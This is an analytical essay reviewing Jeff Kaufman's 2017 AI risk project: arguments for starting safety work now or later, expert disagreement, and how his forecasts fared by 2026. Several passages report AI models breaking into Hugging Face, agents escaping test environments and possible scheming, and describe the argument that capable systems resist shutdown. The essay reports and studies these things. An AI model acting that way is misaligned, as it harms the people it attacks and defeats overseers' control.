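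Kaufman ended by asking his readers whether the 2003 recruitment page should affect his view of current MIRI, and he did not return to the question in September. He acknowledged that the page was old but found it much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's more recent work. Ease of evaluation is a poor reason to give the page much weight, and the page is weak evidence about papers that other people wrote at MIRI more than a decade later. It is better evidence about MIRI's reputation, because an ML researcher who comes across the page first may never read the papers.

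### Safety work on current systems: now or later

Kaufman was more positive about ML-based safety work, such as the research on goals and transparency that Amodei had recommended. If AGI was not many breakthroughs or hardware improvements away, he thought this work was directly relevant. If AGI was further off, he found the case "more complex and somewhat weaker", but he gave several arguments for starting anyway.

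One argument for starting early was that early work lays the groundwork for later work and can open up new lines of research. But Kaufman also thought that discoveries elsewhere in AI and better hardware would make the same research easier later, with less risk of working on something that turned out not to apply. He wasn't sure which consideration was stronger, but after talking to researchers he leaned towards the case for waiting.

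He also saw value in field building. If safety ever became extremely important, it would help to have researchers ready to work on it, a culture of doing it well, and a sense that it was a reasonable academic career. Building this would normally take a lot of resources, but making current systems safer is generally good ML work anyway. Waiting helps less here, because faster hardware doesn't shorten the time it takes to train people or establish a reputation.

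Kaufman also worried that the ML community might come to see safety as something it didn't do. He feared a strong division because the researchers he talked to often had a very negative view of MIRI's work and of Elon Musk's recent comments. He thought a robust group of people who did good ML research and also cared about loss of control would help prevent that division. Waiting does not help prevent it, and could let the hostility become more entrenched.

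Finally, he argued that because forecasting is hard and systems might go from clearly not very capable to extremely capable with little warning, it is always worth having some people working on safety. Kaufman gave no counterargument. This is the most difficult argument for someone who prefers to wait, because later research is more efficient only if there is time to do it.

### The example of cryonics

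Kaufman pointed to cryonics as an example of the kind of division he feared. Its supporters preserve people at low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, hoping that future medicine can revive them. They had fallen out badly with cryobiologists, the scientists whose field was closest to theirs.

Kaufman had read about this in July in Open Philanthropy's research on how new fields grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) picked cases partly for their similarity to the young field of AI risk. Two of them had grown especially slowly: cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. In both, advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of established scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists resented the attention and tried to keep the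 advocates out. According to one cryonicist, who Muehlhauser warned might be biased, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, blocked them from joining professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

On 18 July Kaufman drew the lesson that when a new field gets heavy publicity before it has scientific success, scientists on its border turn against it. The field then lacks people who could do substantial technical work and makes very little progress, and researchers start to avoid neighbouring topics too. He thought superintelligence risk was close to this outcome but could go either way, so it would be a lot better if AI safety developed mainly within ML.

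Muehlhauser was much less sure about the cause. He thought doubts about whether either technology could work might entirely explain the slow growth, and he was very uncertain whether the hostility had made much difference. For AI there was some more direct evidence. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. But the damage seems to have been limited, since most of the ML researchers who answered the 2016 survey took Russell's problem seriously.

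### His advice, and what he left unsure

Kaufman thought AGI was still pretty far away in time and technical work, although he expected existing technology to be enough to automate an enormous range of tasks. He considered it useful to have some people working on AI safety, but thought most of the present value was in field building, because the work itself would be moderately more efficient and more compelling to existing researchers later. He favoured "slow consistent field growth", with the people best suited to the field going into it. He also wanted to bring people with different views together so that they could understand each other faster.

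He left a good deal open:

- whether AI risk should be a high priority
- how capable ML systems were, how capable they would soon be, and how people could influence this
- how many people should work on AI safety
- whether the value of early groundwork outweighs the advantages of waiting, although he leaned towards waiting
- whether ML researchers would turn against safety work
- whether Yudkowsky's early writing should count against current MIRI

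### Analysis: the case for waiting

Kaufman's preference for later work depends on AGI being far away, which is close to the question he had found experts disagreed about. He said he didn't know enough to settle their disagreement, but he still sided with those who thought AGI was distant, and did not explain why.

Some invented numbers show how confident he needed to be that AGI was far off to justify waiting. Suppose that if AGI is far off, a year of safety work is worth 1 now and 1.5 later. If AGI is near, a year of work is worth 10 now and nothing later, because it would come too late. When the chance that AGI is near is p, working now is worth 10p + (1 − p) and waiting is worth 1.5(1 − p), so it is better to start now if p is more than about 5%. If work now is worth only 2 when AGI is near, p has to be more than 20%. In either case, thinking that AGI is probably far off isn't enough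 to justify waiting. The ML researchers in the 2016 survey gave, on average, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years, which is between these two thresholds.

Kaufman also noted that many of the things people wanted to do about AI risk did not depend strongly on how likely disaster was, as long as it was likely enough to be worth trying to prevent. This makes the experts' disagreement a weaker reason for his indecision. Someone who can't tell which experts are right should give some weight to the worried ones, and that may be enough to justify acting. But it doesn't show that AI risk should be a high priority, which also depends on how much good the same people and money could do elsewhere. Kaufman's conclusion didn't make that comparison.

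The best defence of his position is that much of his advice makes sense whether AGI is near or far. He wanted some people to work on safety straight away, in case AGI came soon. If growing the field faster than it produced results would turn ML researchers against safety, it would do harm on any timeline, because they would have to make the systems safe. The defence is weakest on how fast the field should grow. If AGI was near, a field that grew slowly might not have enough researchers in time, and Kaufman had no estimate of how many would be enough.

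## What he has said since, and how his 2017 judgements have held up

By the end of 2026 Kaufman thought there might be very little time left to influence how AI turned out. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, Kaufman (2026) wrote on 5 December that he was "pretty scared" and that nobody should be confident things would go well. He compared the AI companies to people who had strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane accelerating towards the rim of a canyon. They might finish it in time, but he wanted to brake and make sure they built it carefully. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The break-in did little damage, but it suggested to him that the models were poorly aligned and their developers careless.

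### From undecided to scared

Kaufman returned to Google after the 2017 project. In 2022 he left to work on detecting pandemics early at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sewage and other samples. His index of his posts on AI risk has no entries between September 2017 and November 2024, though he did return to his 2015 talk in that time.

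The index resumes with *Personal AI Planning*, where Kaufman explained that he took rapid AI progress seriously in his job, since it could make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but mostly ignored it in his private life. If AI made everyone rich or killed everyone, how he had saved for retirement would hardly matter, so his private decisions mattered most if AI turned out to be a smaller change. In 2025 he added *AI Advances and Detection Strategy* and *Conflicted on AI Politics*. He has also written a retrospective, *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project*, which his opening post of 26 June 2017 now links to.

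Kaufman's work on pandemics seems to have given him a more plausible story of an AI catastrophe. In 2017 he had found all such stories "kind of silly". He has since said it seems pretty plausible for someone to ask a language model how to kill everyone and for the model to walk them through creating a pandemic. A reader replied that this hardly counted as superintelligence, since the person supplies the goal and the model supplies only the knowledge. That seems right. The new example makes an AI catastrophe much easier to picture, but it doesn't support the argument about badly specified goals that Kaufman had started from.

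By November 2026 he was also worried about loss of control. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Kaufman (2026) described a morning spent reading a 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Kaufman thought this was becoming more relevant because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimated that such an explosion would start in 2027. He called the pace of development "completely irresponsible", and had attended a protest for AI regulation the day before.

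In the same post he wrote that he was not an ML expert and could not add much to Good's more technical ideas, so he left those to an appendix written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In 2017 he had given his lack of ML knowledge as the reason he couldn't reach a conclusion, but his 2026 position requires much less of that knowledge. He can say that nobody should be confident of a good outcome because well-informed people still disagree, whereas ranking AI risk above other causes would have required him to decide which experts were right. His estimate of how much time there was to sort this out changed the most.

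### Was AGI far away?

Kaufman wrote in 2017 that AGI was still pretty far away in both time and technical work. He gave no date, so nobody can score this exactly, but his claims about time and technical work have not held up equally well.

On technical work, Kaufman now looks too pessimistic about what existing methods could do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisited a March 2025 article that named four drivers of progress: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models compute longer before answering, and building software around them so they can act as agents. All four were still working. None needed the new theory of intelligence that Wiedenbeck had expected, and the first two are close to what Kaufman meant in 2017 by scaling up current approaches. The transformer, the network design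 behind today's language models, was published in June 2017, the month Kaufman started the project.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. These results cast some doubt on Kaufman's 2017 method, which gave most weight to researchers who had no stake in the answer. But 18 months is a short test, and company heads who always predict rapid progress will do well in any period when progress is rapid.

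Kaufman's 2017 judgement about timing is harder to fault. Nine years later, in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, he still described machines smarter than all of humanity combined as something companies were rushing to build. But that is a higher bar than AGI, and such machines may arrive soon. The AI Futures Project made its forecast for 2027 in response to recent progress in automating AI research.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, like Littman, thinks such machines are still a long way off. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that it is many key innovations away at best, because scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport dismissed this as a warmed-over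 idea from the 1960s and linked to the same paper by Good that Kaufman spent a morning on. But the idea's age doesn't count against it. No machine could do research when Good wrote, and the question now is how much research existing machines can do.

In July 2017, Kaufman suggested that ML-based safety work would be very important if current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years, but not if the chance was below 1%. Those ten years end in July 2027. AGI may well not arrive by then, but an estimate below 1% now looks far too low, because forecasters expect AI to be speeding up its own development that year. By Kaufman's own test, the work Amodei was recommending in 2017 was already very important, and he was wrong to prefer doing much of it later.

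### The bet on driverless cars

One forecast from the project has money and a deadline attached. In his update of 18 July 2017, Kaufman mentioned a 1:9 bet with someone called Dave on whether there would be driverless cars in the next ten years. At those odds, the person who stakes one to win nine makes money on average if their chance of winning is above 10%. The update doesn't record who took which side or what would count as having driverless cars, so the odds could mean that they thought driverless cars were very unlikely or nearly certain.

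The bet runs until July 2027, and the result could depend on how "driverless car" is defined. Waymo already sells rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. If that is enough, whoever bet on driverless cars has won. If it has to be a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere, it is much less clear who will win.

The difference between those two readings is close to the main point of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform a society and still be "normal", and they reject the view of it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Someone who agrees with them can accept that AI has improved quickly and still expect its effects to be manageable. Better forecasts of what models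 can do would not settle this disagreement, which is separate from the one about technical distance.

### Safety work, sooner or later

Kaufman leaned towards thinking that safety research would be moderately more efficient later. He was probably right in a narrow sense. In 2017 nobody could have studied why a group of AI agents breaks out of its test environment, because no such agents existed. In October 2026 Victoria Krakovna, whom he had consulted for the project, was able to ask whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had been scheming.

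The best counterexample is a method from Kaufman's own reading list, published in 2017, for training systems on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Later versions became a standard way to train chatbots, including ChatGPT. Wiedenbeck had thought it very unlikely that methods like this would lead to AGI, and Littman had not expected such research to make AGI safer, but the method transferred to much more capable systems. It is harder to say whether it made the world safer, because it also turned language models into products that people wanted to pay for, which probably brought in money and sped up AI development.

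The argument for waiting relied on there being enough time later, as well as on research being more efficient then, and Kaufman has changed his mind about the time. He now says that companies are rushing to build systems they don't know how to control. If he is right, safety research has fallen behind, and "slow consistent field growth" looks like poor advice in hindsight, although nobody can say how much a bigger field in 2018 would have achieved. His call to slow AI development still fits his old view that safety research is more productive once people have powerful systems to study. If that view is correct, slowing down at that point gives researchers more time when their work is most productive.

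### Would researchers find it more compelling?

Kaufman's most successful prediction has been that existing researchers would find safety work more compelling later. By 2026 it was attracting people from well outside ML. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) described how Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman did so partly because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone, and partly because he did not see much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

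Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. He wasn't an expert and didn't share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he didn't know how worried he should be and wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. Kaufman was in much the same position when he started his project in June 2017.

People inside the companies had become more outspoken too. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Both chose to work on AI at companies that talk about its dangers, so we can't infer from their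 views what the average researcher thinks. But they do show that Kaufman's fear that ML researchers would decide safety was something they didn't do has not come true, at least at Anthropic, which does its own safety research.

Carl Franzen was unmoved. He worried less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. The reader who objected to Kaufman's pandemic example was also more afraid of what people might do with AI than of what it might do by itself.

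### Theory after nine years

Kaufman was pessimistic in 2017 about MIRI's theoretical programme, and by 2025 MIRI was putting its hopes in policy instead. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares and Yudkowsky, set out the organisation's current view in *The Problem*. They expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, but argued that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. They were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it was still two decades away.

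MIRI's turn to policy gives Kaufman's judgement only limited support. MIRI still thinks that people are building systems they don't understand, which was the starting point of its research programme. Its own examples of useful theory, such as Shannon's work on chess, had taken decades to lead to practical results, and an organisation that expects superintelligence soon has good reason to turn to policy even if the theory was sound. We can infer from the change that the theory was not ready in time, but not whether Kaufman was right that theory can hardly ever advance an engineering field.

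Tsimerman's institute is a new attempt at something similar, since it aims to have mathematicians give AI safety a better theoretical foundation. But Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Gowers defended the effort by calculating that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the 0.1%, which is only a supposition. Kaufman's complaint from 2015 still applies, because if the mathematicians proved the wrong theorems, nobody would be able to tell that they hadn't reduced the risk at all.

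### The people he had consulted

Dario Amodei's role has changed the most. In 2017 he was a researcher who told Kaufman that work on goals was falling behind work on capabilities. He is now the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems. Franzen reported that in September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development, with more outside observers, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His worry is the same as in 2017, when he wanted safety research to speed up, but he now also wants capabilities work to slow down. Kaufman would presumably agree about the pacing, but he now counts the AI companies among the causes of the danger.

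Paul Christiano worked in government for a time, becoming head of AI safety at the United States' new AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that develops tools for understanding AI systems. Amodei had recommended this kind of transparency research to Kaufman.

### Why experts disagree: larger studies

Kaufman published only four interviews, and others have since put similar questions to far more people. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to the leading ML conferences. Gates asked when they expected very capable general AI, then asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Asking about timing and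 each argument separately improved on Kaufman's looser conversations, because someone can think AGI is close and still reject either argument. Gates's interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly useful as history.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas, their objections and their reactions to the main arguments. The answers fell into two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

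Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Russell's premise that a capable system will try to preserve itself whatever its task. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

The sceptics' lack of concern could explain their unfamiliarity with the argument just as well as the reverse, since people who find a subject unconvincing don't usually read much about it. The 2016 survey also gives a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the cause of the scepticism, because its respondents had Russell's argument in front of them and most still ranked work on it below other work in the field. Field's two clusters seem more useful for Kaufman's question. In 2017 he had tried to trace the disagreement to how far away researchers thought AGI was. But two researchers could agree about that and still disagree about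 the risk, if one expects a very capable tool and the other expects something with aims of its own.
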